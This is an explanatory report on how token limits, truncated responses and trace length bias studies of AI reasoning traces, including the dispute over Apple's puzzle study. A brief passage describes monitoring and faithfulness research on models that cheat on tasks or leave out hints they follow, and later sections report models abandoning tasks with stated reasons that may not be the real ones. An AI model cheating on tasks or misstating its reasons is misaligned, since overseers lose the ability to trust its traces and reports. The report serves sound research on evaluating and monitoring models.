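# How token limits, truncation and trace length distort studies of AI reasoning traces

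## Token limits, unfinished reasoning and trace length

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. On a mathematics problem, for example, it might try an approach, calculate and check the result. This written working is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers study traces because they are one of the few readable records of how a model came to an answer, and AI developers hope to use them to catch bad behaviour before it does harm. Cut-off traces and differences in trace length can mislead these studies. Some traces stop partway because whoever runs a model usually caps the amount of text it may generate. The traces that do finish differ enormously in length, often for reasons unrelated to what researchers want to measure.

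### How the limit works

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A reasoning model typically produces the trace first and then the answer, in one continuous sequence. According to OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Reasoning models*, the trace can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

The token limit is the largest number of tokens the model may generate in one response. Programmers set it mainly to control cost. Tokens in the trace and the answer both count toward the limit, and generation stops when the total reaches it, so the answer, which comes last, is the part that gets cut off. *Steering thinking*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, warns that a limit chosen for responses without a trace is often too small once the model starts reasoning on hard requests. A model can use all its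 tokens on the trace and return no visible text. OpenAI recommends that programmers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the trace and answer together when they first experiment.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports an extreme case. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ran with its reasoning switched on and a limit of 256 tokens. The average trace was 256 tokens long and the average answer zero. Every response hit the limit, and measured accuracy was 8.4%. (That it was above zero at all is presumably because the scoring rule found a few correct numbers in the unfinished traces.)

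The same thing happens by accident in ordinary research. *Same question, different history* (2026), an audit of how language models treat national identity and credit, included two reasoning models under a fixed token limit. glm-5.1 gave a complete answer in only about 23% of cases, and minimax-m2.7 in about 80%. The researchers switched off reasoning in both models, raised the limit for minimax-m2.7, and ran them again. Completion rose to about 95% for glm-5.1 and 99% for minimax-m2.7. This is a sensible fix for an audit of answers, although both models were then answering without the reasoning they use by default. It would not work for a study of traces, because switching off reasoning removes the traces.

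Most services return each response with a stop reason, a field that records why generation ended. In Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, "end_turn" means the model finished naturally and "max_tokens" means it reached the token limit. Other companies use different names. NVIDIA's software documentation page *Enum Finish Reason* lists "max_tokens" under the same heading as OpenAI's "length".

The stop reason distinguishes responses truncated by the token limit from other unfinished responses. A response may also be unfinished because the model declined the request or because the conversation filled the model's context window, the total amount of text it can handle at once. Raising the token limit helps in neither case. A response can also end naturally and still be useless. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) describes a model that answered multiple-choice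 questions with a computed value instead of an option letter, which the grader could not match to any option. So it's worth counting stop reasons and usable answers separately.

### One question, three responses

In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) had ten model configurations answer questions from MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. Each configuration answered each question ten times under a limit of 4,096 tokens. They turned off the models' separate thinking mode and asked for step-by-step working, so the trace and the answer form one text. One question was to find the least odd prime factor of 2019<sup>8</sup> + 1, which is 97.

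Any odd prime that divides this number must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 16. This rules out every candidate below 97 except 17, which does not divide it. In one response, Qwen3-8B used this shortcut and reached 97 after 1,478 tokens. In another, it started the same way but miscalculated the remainder of 6,241 divided by 97 as 13 instead of 33, so it rejected 97 and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. In a third, it tested small primes one at a time and reached the 4,096-token limit while testing 43, so we don't know what it would have answered.

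A response's natural length, *T*, is the number of tokens it would have had with no limit. If the limit is *C*, the researcher sees only the recorded length, min(*T*, *C*), which is the smaller of *T* and *C*. Each response is either correct, incorrect or unfinished.

| Response | Recorded length, min(*T*, *C*) | Natural length, *T* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 97 | 1,478 | 1,478 | Correct |
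| Answers 353 | 3,032 | 3,032 | Incorrect |
| Still testing 43 | 4,096 | More than 4,096 | Unfinished |

The natural length of the last response is right-censored, meaning that researchers know only that it exceeds a certain value. The term comes from fields like medicine. If a patient is still alive when a five-year trial ends, researchers know only that the patient survived for more than five years. Recording exactly five years would understate average survival, and dropping the patient would understate it further, because the patients still alive at the end lived longest. Similarly, the mean recorded length of the three responses above is 2,869 tokens, which is too low, and leaving out the unfinished one lowers it to 2,255.

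The truncation rate is the share of responses that the token limit cuts off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026), which studies limits shared by the trace and the answer, defines it as the probability that the natural length exceeds the limit, or Pr(*T* > *C*) in this report's notation.

All of this assumes that *T* does not depend on *C*. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption. They cut recorded responses short to estimate the effect of a lower limit, which works only if changing the limit leaves the text before the cut unchanged. That seems reasonable for a plain limit, but it fails for the feature described in Anthropic's *Task budgets*, where the model sees a running countdown of its remaining tokens and paces itself accordingly. A smaller budget then changes the natural length. Older Claude models accept a separate budget for the trace alone, which Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes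 as a target rather than a strict cap. Two studies that both report "a budget of 10,000 tokens" may therefore have used different kinds of limit.

### Two accuracies from the same responses

Suppose a model gives 100 responses under a token limit. It finishes 60 with a correct answer and 10 with a wrong one, and the other 30 run out of tokens. If unfinished responses count as wrong, accuracy is 60/100, or 60%. Finished-only accuracy, which excludes unfinished responses, is 60/70, or 85.7%.

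Both calculations are right, but they have different uses. Someone who has to work within this limit will get a correct answer 60% of the time. The 85.7% figure is more useful for deciding whether to believe an answer the model has finished. Researchers often want a third figure, the accuracy the model would have with no limit. That could be anything from 60% to 90%, depending on how many of the 30 unfinished responses would have ended in a correct answer.

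The two accuracies can also move in opposite directions. If the researcher raises the limit far enough for all 30 unfinished responses to complete, and 15 of them are correct, accuracy over all responses rises from 60% to 75%, while finished-only accuracy falls from 85.7% to 75%. The finished-only figure falls even though the model is the same, because hard questions tend to need more tokens and so mostly easier ones had finished under the low limit.

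In all ten configurations that Jiang and colleagues tested, the rate at which unfinished responses reached a correct answer rose early and then declined, so responses still running late were less likely to go on to reach one. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, *The Coupling Tax* found that 99.0% of responses that ended naturally within 512 tokens were correct, against 31.8% of those that hit the limit. This gap does not measure how much harder the questions with long responses were, because part of it comes from the truncation itself. A response cut off before it gives an answer can score only if the grading procedure recovers one from the partial text.

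The choice of denominator matters more when more responses are missing. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) tested how language models reason about preferences, and 185 of its 8,640 responses were truncated. Accuracy was 83.46% over all responses and 85.29% over the complete ones, a small difference. The difference was larger when the study sorted its tasks into groups of six and measured how often a model got all six right. One truncated response makes a whole group incomplete, so losing 2% of the responses affected 10% of the groups. The score was 34.86% over all groups and 38.73% over the complete ones.

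Token limits can distort comparisons between models even more. The counts below come from Jiang and colleagues, who collected 13,870 responses to their evaluation questions from each configuration. Gemma4 is a family of open models from Google.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Unfinished | Accuracy, all responses | Finished-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 12,115 | 1,625 | 130 | 87.3% | 88.2% |
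| Qwen3.5 9B | 12,235 | 285 | 1,350 | 88.2% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3.5 35B A3B | 12,711 | 211 | 948 | 91.6% | 98.4% |
| Gemma4 31B | 13,496 | 330 | 44 | 97.3% | 97.6% |

Qwen3 14B and Qwen3.5 9B score about the same over all responses, but Qwen3 14B mostly fails by giving wrong answers, while Qwen3.5 9B mostly fails by running out of tokens. Gemma4 31B leads Qwen3.5 35B A3B by almost six points over all responses and trails it slightly among finished ones, so a researcher could rank either model first in good faith. However, the finished-only comparison is biased against Gemma4 31B. It finished nearly everything, presumably including many of the hard questions on which the Qwen3.5 models ran out of tokens, which would lower its finished-only accuracy.

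A limit of 4,096 tokens is tight by current standards, and a larger limit reduces truncation but may not eliminate it. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared models with thinking on and off under a limit of 32,768 tokens. On AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, models with thinking on still answered slightly less often in some comparisons because more of their responses hit the limit, with a truncation rate of about 9%. The paper argues that such comparisons are meaningful only if both conditions produce answers at similar rates. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy may reflect which responses the grader could score.

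### Length when every trace finishes

A high enough token limit prevents truncation, and with it the missing data from responses that stop early. Finished traces will still differ in length, which makes the results harder to interpret. A study can have either problem without the other.

Difficulty is the most obvious reason finished traces differ in length. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, notes that reasoning models tend to write longer traces on problems that take people longer. *m2sv* (2026), which tests models on matching maps to street-level views, found that the traces of Google's Gemini 3 Pro grew steadily longer from easy to hard items. But two smaller models that the researchers had trained further on the task wrote traces of nearly constant length whatever the difficulty.

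Hard questions produce both longer traces and more errors, so long traces can contain more wrong answers than short ones even if the extra reasoning does no harm. Difficulty here is a confounder, a factor that affects both things being compared and so creates or hides an association between them. Researchers can hold it constant, for example by comparing several attempts at the same question. The 1,478-token and 3,032-token responses above were to the same question, so the difference between them can't come from its difficulty.

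Researchers should not adjust for mediators, which are factors through which a cause has its effect. Suppose a researcher instructs a model to double-check its arithmetic, and the model writes more, catches some slips and gets more answers right. The additional checking is a mediator. If the researcher then compares only traces of equal length, with and without the instruction, the comparison will leave out much of the benefit of that checking, and the instruction may look useless.

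Length can play either role, and researchers can't tell which from the numbers alone. They have to argue it from how the data were produced and the question they are studying. Truncation raises the same difficulty. If switching on a model's reasoning makes its responses longer, and some of them then hit the limit, the lost answers are a real drawback for anyone who must use the model under that limit, but they make it harder to measure whether reasoning leads to better answers.

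### What studies of traces try to find out

Faithfulness studies measure how far a trace reflects what produced the answer. In one common design, researchers plant a hint in the question and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it in the trace. A longer trace gives the model more room to mention the hint, and truncation may cut the trace off before the model does so. In another design, researchers delete or alter part of the trace and see whether the answer changes.

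Monitoring studies measure how well a human or model reading a trace can detect behaviour such as an attempt to cheat on a task. If cheating takes more tokens than honest work, a monitor could do well just by flagging long traces.

Trace-feature studies look for properties of the trace, or of the model's internal states while it writes, that correlate with correct answers or with hard problems. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measured how direct a path those internal states took during generation. Longer responses had less direct paths in both reasoning models and ordinary ones. Harder problems also drew longer responses, so directness fell with difficulty in both types of model before any adjustment for length. Reasoning models differed from ordinary ones only after the researchers adjusted for length, and most clearly on competitive programming problems.

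## Apple's puzzle study and the dispute over output limits

A widely publicized dispute about token limits began in June 2025 with an Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain point. Traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shorter again near that point. The researchers suggested that current models may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning. Critics replied that the models had reached the output token limit before they could finish writing their answers.

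The critics were right about the largest puzzles but wrong about most of the others. We can say this with some confidence because software can check a puzzle solution move by move, which shows whether a response went wrong before the output limit could affect it.

### The puzzles and the results

The study used four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is present. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. A number *N* sets the size of each puzzle, such as the number of disks or pairs.

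Apple's team mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without a long trace. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its non-reasoning model, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model derived from R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The team analysed 25 responses per model at each puzzle size. A simulator played out the moves in each answer, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

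On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference in Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the two puzzles where the team tried it. The drop in trace length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most responses ended well below the output limit.

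### How many tokens a solution needs

Most of the argument was about Tower of Hanoi, because its solutions get long very quickly. The player may move only one disk at a time, always from the top of a stack, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

To move *N* disks, the player must first move the *N* − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk, then the smaller disks back on top of it. The minimum number of moves, *M*(*N*), is therefore 2*M*(*N* − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, so two disks take 3, three take 7 and four take 15. In general, *N* disks take 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

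In the format that Apple's prompt required, [1, 0, 2] means "move disk 1 from peg 0 to peg 2". Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, estimated that each move takes about 8 tokens. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, put it at 10. The table applies both estimates to the list of moves alone.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens at 8 per move | Tokens at 10 per move | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
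|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,040 | 2,550 | 3–4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 8,184 | 10,230 | 13–16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 32,760 | 40,950 | 51–64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 65,528 | 81,910 | 102–128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 262,136 | 327,670 | 410–512% |

With 13 or more disks, the full list of moves doesn't fit within the output limit, so even a perfect reasoner would fail. The first version of Apple's study included puzzles of this size, and the results on these don't measure reasoning.

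Twelve disks is a borderline case. The list fits, leaving 23,000 to 31,000 tokens for the trace. Khan and colleagues point out that traces took 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately hard puzzles, which would just fit. However, Apple's prompt told models to write out the complete list whenever they explored a solution in the trace. Writing it once in the trace and again in the answer would take at least 65,520 tokens, slightly over the limit.

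With eight disks, a model could write the full solution about 25 times before reaching the token limit. It could still run out if it used nearly all of its tokens on something else, but the length of the solution wouldn't be the cause.

### Lawsen's comment

The most widely shared reply to Apple was Lawsen's comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote. It claimed that the Tower of Hanoi tests reached the output limit, that the automated scoring couldn't distinguish models that failed from models that declined to write out the full solution, and that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

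The revised comment counts the list of moves once, which means a 64,000-token limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, and concedes that most models collapsed well before that. The original version assumed that a model rewrites the whole list at every step of its reasoning, but readers pointed out that models don't write their traces this way. Under that assumption, the number of tokens would grow with the square of the number of moves, and the limit would allow only six or seven disks. The models began to fail near that size, which made the limit look like a very good explanation.

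In the revised comment, Lawsen kept the conclusion but changed the explanation, arguing that models stop early because they expect a solution to be too long. Lawsen cites a response that ended with "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This explanation could be true even if no response ever reached the limit, and it needs different evidence.

In the comment, Lawsen also describes a small experiment in which four models were asked to write a program in the language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks, rather than to list every move themselves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens per response but gives no scores, and acknowledges in a footnote that the budget was too small to run enough trials for reliable statistics.

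More trials would not have helped much, because the experiment tests a different ability from the one Apple tested. The same short program works for any number of disks, so writing it for 15 is no harder than writing it for 3, and models have presumably seen it many times in training. The result suggests that the models know the method, as does Apple's finding that supplying the method didn't help. Apple's test measured whether a model can carry out the method for hundreds of steps without a mistake. When the model writes a program instead, a computer carries out those steps.

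Khan and colleagues gave models code tools for River Crossing, and their results have the same limitation. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes declared solvable puzzles impossible. With tools, it solved a puzzle with 20 pairs. The improvement is useful in practice, but it doesn't explain why the model failed without tools.

The River Crossing claim was correct. Six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that holds three people, and Apple had counted every response to these puzzles as a failure. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where few valid solutions exist. Part of the collapse Apple reported was therefore due to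 a test error unrelated to tokens.

Lawsen has since said that the comment was a joke and contained many errors, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Kellogg (2025), in *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral*, quotes Lawsen as saying it was meant as "obvious satire". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, took this as further reason to think that Apple's results stand, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. We don't think Lawsen's intention should matter much, because the River Crossing claim is right and the original token estimate is wrong whether or not the comment was a joke.

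### Where the first wrong move comes

Shojaee and colleagues answered their critics in a revised version of the paper. They removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They also pointed out that models began to collapse at seven or eight disks, and that the first wrong move came early. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255, though another passage in the same appendix gives around move 50. With ten disks, it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023 moves.

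Where the first illegal move occurs is a good test for truncation, because a plain token limit doesn't change the text before the cut. If move 40 is illegal, the answer is wrong no matter how many tokens the model has left. At 10 tokens per move, the first 40 moves take up only about 400 tokens of the answer.

*BeyondBench* (2025), a collection of reasoning tests, includes a failure that a higher output limit would not have prevented. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was given a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. Its first 22 moves were correct, but on move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on a peg that held the smaller disk 3. It made more invalid moves, then ended the list at move 63 with a statement that all the disks had reached the right peg.

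If every move is legal but the list is incomplete, researchers need to check the stop reason.

An early error rules out truncation as the cause, but the model may still have skipped the work. Chan (2025), in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, reproduced part of Apple's experiment and read the responses. From nine disks up, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would write that the task needed too many tokens, describe the correct method, and then give a wrong list of moves without working through them. Such a list could easily contain an early mistake, even though the stated reason for skipping the work was the number of tokens. However, the models Apple tested began to fail at seven or eight disks, which is below the size at which Chan saw this behavior.

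Output limits are even less likely to explain the failures on puzzles with shorter solutions. In Apple's tests, models mostly failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and they made their first wrong move as early as move 4. Performance on Checker Jumping collapsed at four checkers of each colour, which takes 24 moves. Writing out either solution takes at most a few hundred tokens.

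The River Crossing failures seem to depend on the model and the wording, so they aren't evidence of a fundamental barrier. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the puzzle when the boat held two, the capacity Apple used for three pairs. Chan noticed that models seemed to do much better on the three-pair puzzle under its more familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals".

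### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues also suggested that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, it completes *m* moves without a mistake with probability *p*<sup>*m*</sup>. At 99.99% accuracy per move, it would solve a 13-disk puzzle 44% of the time. An apparent collapse could therefore come from a small, constant error rate applied to longer solutions.

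This effect is real, but a constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 99%, its error rate was about 0.03% per move, and it should have solved eight-disk puzzles about 92% of the time, but its accuracy had collapsed by then. The error rate per move must have risen on larger puzzles, perhaps because the disks were harder to track or because the model took shortcuts.

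Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether randomness in choosing tokens caused the collapse. They ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always picks the most likely next token instead of choosing partly at random. It still collapsed at eight disks. With the usual randomness it did slightly better, solving 18.2% of puzzles at that size. So unlucky random choices don't explain the collapse, although a model can also make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token.

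### Solving the puzzle in smaller pieces

If long answers were the problem, models should do better when they can answer in short pieces. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this on Tower of Hanoi with three to ten disks, running ten trials at each size. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position where the last one ended. The model still failed consistently with around eight or more disks.

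Each answer in this experiment was much shorter than a full solution, which is strong evidence against the output limit as the cause. The comparison with Apple's results is only rough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't in the original study and the researchers had to estimate Apple's success rates from its published graphs. In another version, two copies of the model took turns proposing moves. They did worse, beginning to struggle at four disks, and often made legal moves that shifted the same disks back and forth.

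Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, checked for truncation more directly. They tested Claude and DeepSeek models on puzzles of up to eight disks, with a limit of 30,000 tokens. Accuracy still collapsed, even though no response hit the limit.

Their result also counts against Lawsen's original estimate, which Su and colleagues repeated as 5 × (2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1)<sup>2</sup> tokens, or about 325,000 for eight disks. If the estimate had been accurate, every complete eight-disk response would have been far longer than 30,000 tokens.

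Su and colleagues then let models make one move at a time with a software tool that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to write out a long list of moves or remember where the disks were, yet they failed on smaller puzzles than before, often because they went in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, so their results don't show exactly where the collapse begins. The results are more convincing as a check on truncation, since one run is enough to see that a response stayed under the limit.

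We think these experiments, together with the early errors, settle the narrower question of how far the output limit explains the failures. The limit guarantees failure at 13 disks or more and may contribute at 12, but it doesn't explain the failures at seven to ten.

### Could an expected limit explain shorter traces?

Apple's other main finding was that traces get shorter on the hardest puzzles. Truncation alone can't produce this pattern if researchers record the length of a truncated response as the limit. If traces would naturally keep getting longer as puzzles grow, the average recorded length will rise and then level off as more responses are cut off, rather than fall.

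Measured trace length can fall if truncated responses drop out of the data. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only responses that followed the requested format, including a list of moves, and a response that ran out of tokens could easily fail this check. The filter may have removed some responses at eight disks. DeepSeek-R1's success rate there was 18.2%, which would fit 4 out of 22 responses but can't be a share of 25, since any share of 25 is a multiple of 4%. Still, most responses ended well below the limit, so we doubt that the filter explains the shorter traces.

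Lawsen's revised comment offers the better candidate explanation, that models give up because they expect to run out of tokens. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) studied this directly in six models, using Tower of Hanoi puzzles of up to 12 disks. A panel of language models checked each trace for statements that the task was too much to handle within the available tokens. Among failed responses, 73.4% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% from DeepSeek-R1, the two reasoning models whose traces Apple could read, abandoned the task with such a statement. The share was 41.6% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

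So giving up is common, at least in some models, but it's less clear that they stop because they expect to hit a limit. The panel also counted phrases like "too complex to solve completely", which may be about difficulty more than tokens. A model's stated reason for stopping may also not be the real one. Igbinedion and colleagues found that models overestimated their token use by about 24% in responses with such statements and underestimated it by 19% in the others. But they asked for these estimates after the model had finished, so the estimates can't show what made it stop.

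This behaviour is also a doubtful explanation for shorter traces, because incorrect responses with such statements used more tokens on average than incorrect responses without them. Such statements were more common on harder puzzles, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, if giving up were the main reason for shorter traces, we would expect the responses with such statements to be shorter.

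Effort also falls when the answer is short. In the stepwise experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer tokens per request once the puzzles became too hard, although each request asked for the same number of moves. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (2025), which predates Apple's study, found that o3-mini's traces got shorter once a grid puzzle passed a certain size. An answer to that puzzle presumably takes far fewer tokens than a list of a thousand moves.

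Failed attempts at mathematics problems can also get shorter as the problems get harder. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted problems into four levels of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest levels, the average length of failed attempts fell from 101,700 to 73,900 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79,100 to 54,800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

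Those figures probably exaggerate the effect. Models solve some of the easiest problems, and their failed attempts at these tend to be unusually long, whereas they fail almost every attempt at the hardest problems. Across all attempts, the drop for DeepSeek V4 Pro was much smaller, from 62,800 to 54,800 tokens, and Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

We think an expected output limit explains some of the failures on long Tower of Hanoi puzzles, especially for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, but probably not why models generally write less on very hard problems. A direct test would be to tell a model different token limits while keeping the real limit the same. If its traces got shorter when the stated limit was lower, that would be much better evidence than the model's own explanation.

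### Newer models

Sharp drops in accuracy on these puzzles have persisted in more recent models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing and Checker Jumping. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and often fell by more than 50% beyond a size that varied by puzzle. The study came out in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models released since.

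Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine reasoning should get worse gradually as puzzles grow, and that a sudden drop points to brittle shortcuts. We don't find this convincing for Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves doubles with every disk. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 77% of eight-disk puzzles, 36% with ten disks and 2% with twelve. On a graph this would look like a collapse, even though the model's accuracy on each move stayed the same.

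## A benefit of thinking that vanished when the limit was raised

In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, critics blamed the token limit for failures that mostly had other causes. A token limit can also make reasoning look helpful when it isn't. Jo (2026) nearly drew that false conclusion because of a token limit, and explains how in *Committed Before Reasoning*.

### The car-wash question

A user who wants to wash a car asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but models often recommend walking because the distance is short.

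Larger and newer models also struggle with questions of this kind. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 such questions, and the best of twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of them. They selected questions that made models fail, so the result doesn't measure how often such mistakes happen in everyday use.

Jo put the car-wash question to Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, under five system prompts (instructions that come before the user's question). The prompts came from Jo's earlier experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). For each combination, Jo collected one response at temperature zero and 20 with some randomness, for 210 in total. Jo counted a response as wrong if its first recommendation was to walk, so a response with no recommendation did not count as wrong.

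In the first run, the limit was 1,024 tokens. With thinking on, the model was wrong in 45% to 95% of responses, depending on the prompt. With thinking off, it was wrong in 85% to 100%, so thinking seemed to help. But 35 of the thinking responses contained no recommendation. Jo read them and found that 31 had hit the limit in the middle of the trace. The other four had finished without recommending either option.

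Jo then generated all the thinking responses again with a limit of 4,096 tokens, and none of them hit it. These are the error rates for the 20 randomized responses in each combination:

| System prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Role of expert adviser | 90% | 90% |
| Role and a fixed answer structure | 100% | 100% |
| Role and a user profile saying the car is in the driveway | 100% | 85% |
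| Role, answer structure and profile | 100% | 85% |

Most of the benefit disappeared, but perhaps not all. Including the responses at temperature zero, the model was wrong in 100 of 105 responses with thinking off and 94 of 105 with thinking on, a gap of about six percentage points. In the first run, the gap was at least 29 points, because 35 of the 105 thinking responses gave no answer and at most 70 could have counted as wrong.

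The remaining gap may be real. Nine of the ten recommendations to drive came from thinking responses. If thinking made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time, assuming the responses are independent. But the result covers one question and one small model, and the whole difference comes from two of the five prompts.

Jo was right to repeat every thinking response and not just the truncated ones. Suppose 70% of responses would finish within the lower limit. If a researcher keeps those and draws new responses to replace the other 30%, about 70% of the replacements will also be short. Short responses will then make up 91% of the data instead of 70%. This skews the measured accuracy whenever short and long responses differ in accuracy, unless the model always produces the same text for the same prompt.

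### Four ways to count the same responses

In this invented example, the measured benefit of thinking depends on how researchers treat unfinished responses. A model answers the car-wash question 20 times with thinking on. It gives the wrong answer, "walk", 12 times, says "drive" twice, and runs out of tokens six times. With thinking off, it finishes all 20 responses and says "walk" in 17 of them, an error rate of 85%.

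| Treatment of the six unfinished responses | Error rate, thinking on | Apparent effect of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not wrong | 12/20 = 60% | 25 points fewer errors |
| Leave them out | 12/14 = 86% | Almost none |
| Count them as wrong | 18/20 = 90% | 5 points more errors |
| Report them separately | 60% wrong, 10% right, 30% unfinished | Unknown, from 25 points fewer errors to 5 points more |

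Every row uses the same responses, but thinking appears to help a lot, do nothing or do slight harm depending on the row. If five of the six unfinished responses would have ended in "walk", the error rate with no limit would be 17/20, the same as with thinking off.

Jo's measure corresponds to the first row. If software looks for one kind of outcome, such as a wrong recommendation, it counts any response in which it doesn't find that outcome as the alternative. An unfinished response can therefore count as good without anyone deciding that it is.

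The same default can also lower a model's score. In Jo's earlier experiment, the first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked a response as ambiguous if it contained both. Every response that discussed both options therefore failed, and the success rate was 0% under every prompt. With better scoring, it ranged from 0% to 100%.

### When unfinished responses count as failures

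Most tests of mathematics or programming grade whether the answer is correct, so a response that hits the token limit before giving an answer fails. This makes thinking look worse, because thinking responses are longer and more of them hit the limit.

*The Coupling Tax* measured how large this effect can be. With a limit of 512 tokens for the trace and answer together, Qwen3-8B solved 93.1% of the GSM8K word problems with thinking off, using 152 tokens on average, and 56.9% with thinking on, using 460. Only 37.4% of the thinking responses finished within the limit.

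The overall accuracy is an average over finished and truncated responses. Let *F*(*C*) be the share of responses that finish within the limit *C*, so that 1 − *F*(*C*) is the truncation rate. Let *a*<sub>c</sub> be the accuracy of the finished responses and *a*<sub>t</sub> the accuracy of the truncated ones. Then

accuracy(*C*) = *F*(*C*) × *a*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *F*(*C*)) × *a*<sub>t</sub>

For Qwen3-8B at 512 tokens, this is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8%, or 37.0% + 19.9%, which gives the observed 56.9%. The finished responses were almost all correct, so nearly all of the errors came from truncated ones. The formula is true by definition, so the match is not evidence for a theory.

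Accuracy on finished responses alone would be just as misleading. With thinking on, it is 99.0%, almost six points above the 93.1% the model scored with thinking off. But the responses finished with thinking on are mostly to easier problems, whereas the model finished 99.7% of its responses with thinking off. Excluding unfinished responses changes the apparent effect of thinking from a 36-point loss to a gain of almost six points.

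The value of *a*<sub>t</sub> depends heavily on how the grader extracts answers. In this experiment, the grader first looked for a boxed answer or a marker such as "Final answer", and otherwise took the last number in the text. If a model runs out of tokens while checking an answer it has already found, the last number may well be correct, although a correct last number could also be a coincidence.

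Other scoring rules give very different accuracies for the same responses. Crediting only responses that finished would give 37.0%. Requiring an explicit "Final answer" marker would give less than 6%, because only 6.1% of the responses had one. The paper presents the drop to below 6% as evidence that truncated traces rarely contain a usable answer, and concludes that its main figures understate how much thinking lowers accuracy. However, most of the finished responses had no marker either, so the strict rule also rejects correct answers that were not truncated. It would also ruin the comparison with thinking off, where accuracy at a limit of 256 tokens was 87.5% but only 0.6% of responses had the marker.

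The disadvantage shrinks as the limit rises, and it can reverse. The paper also tested Qwen3-8B on 1,187 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, using five tasks that aren't mathematical:

| Token limit | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 49.9% | 16.6% |
| 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% |
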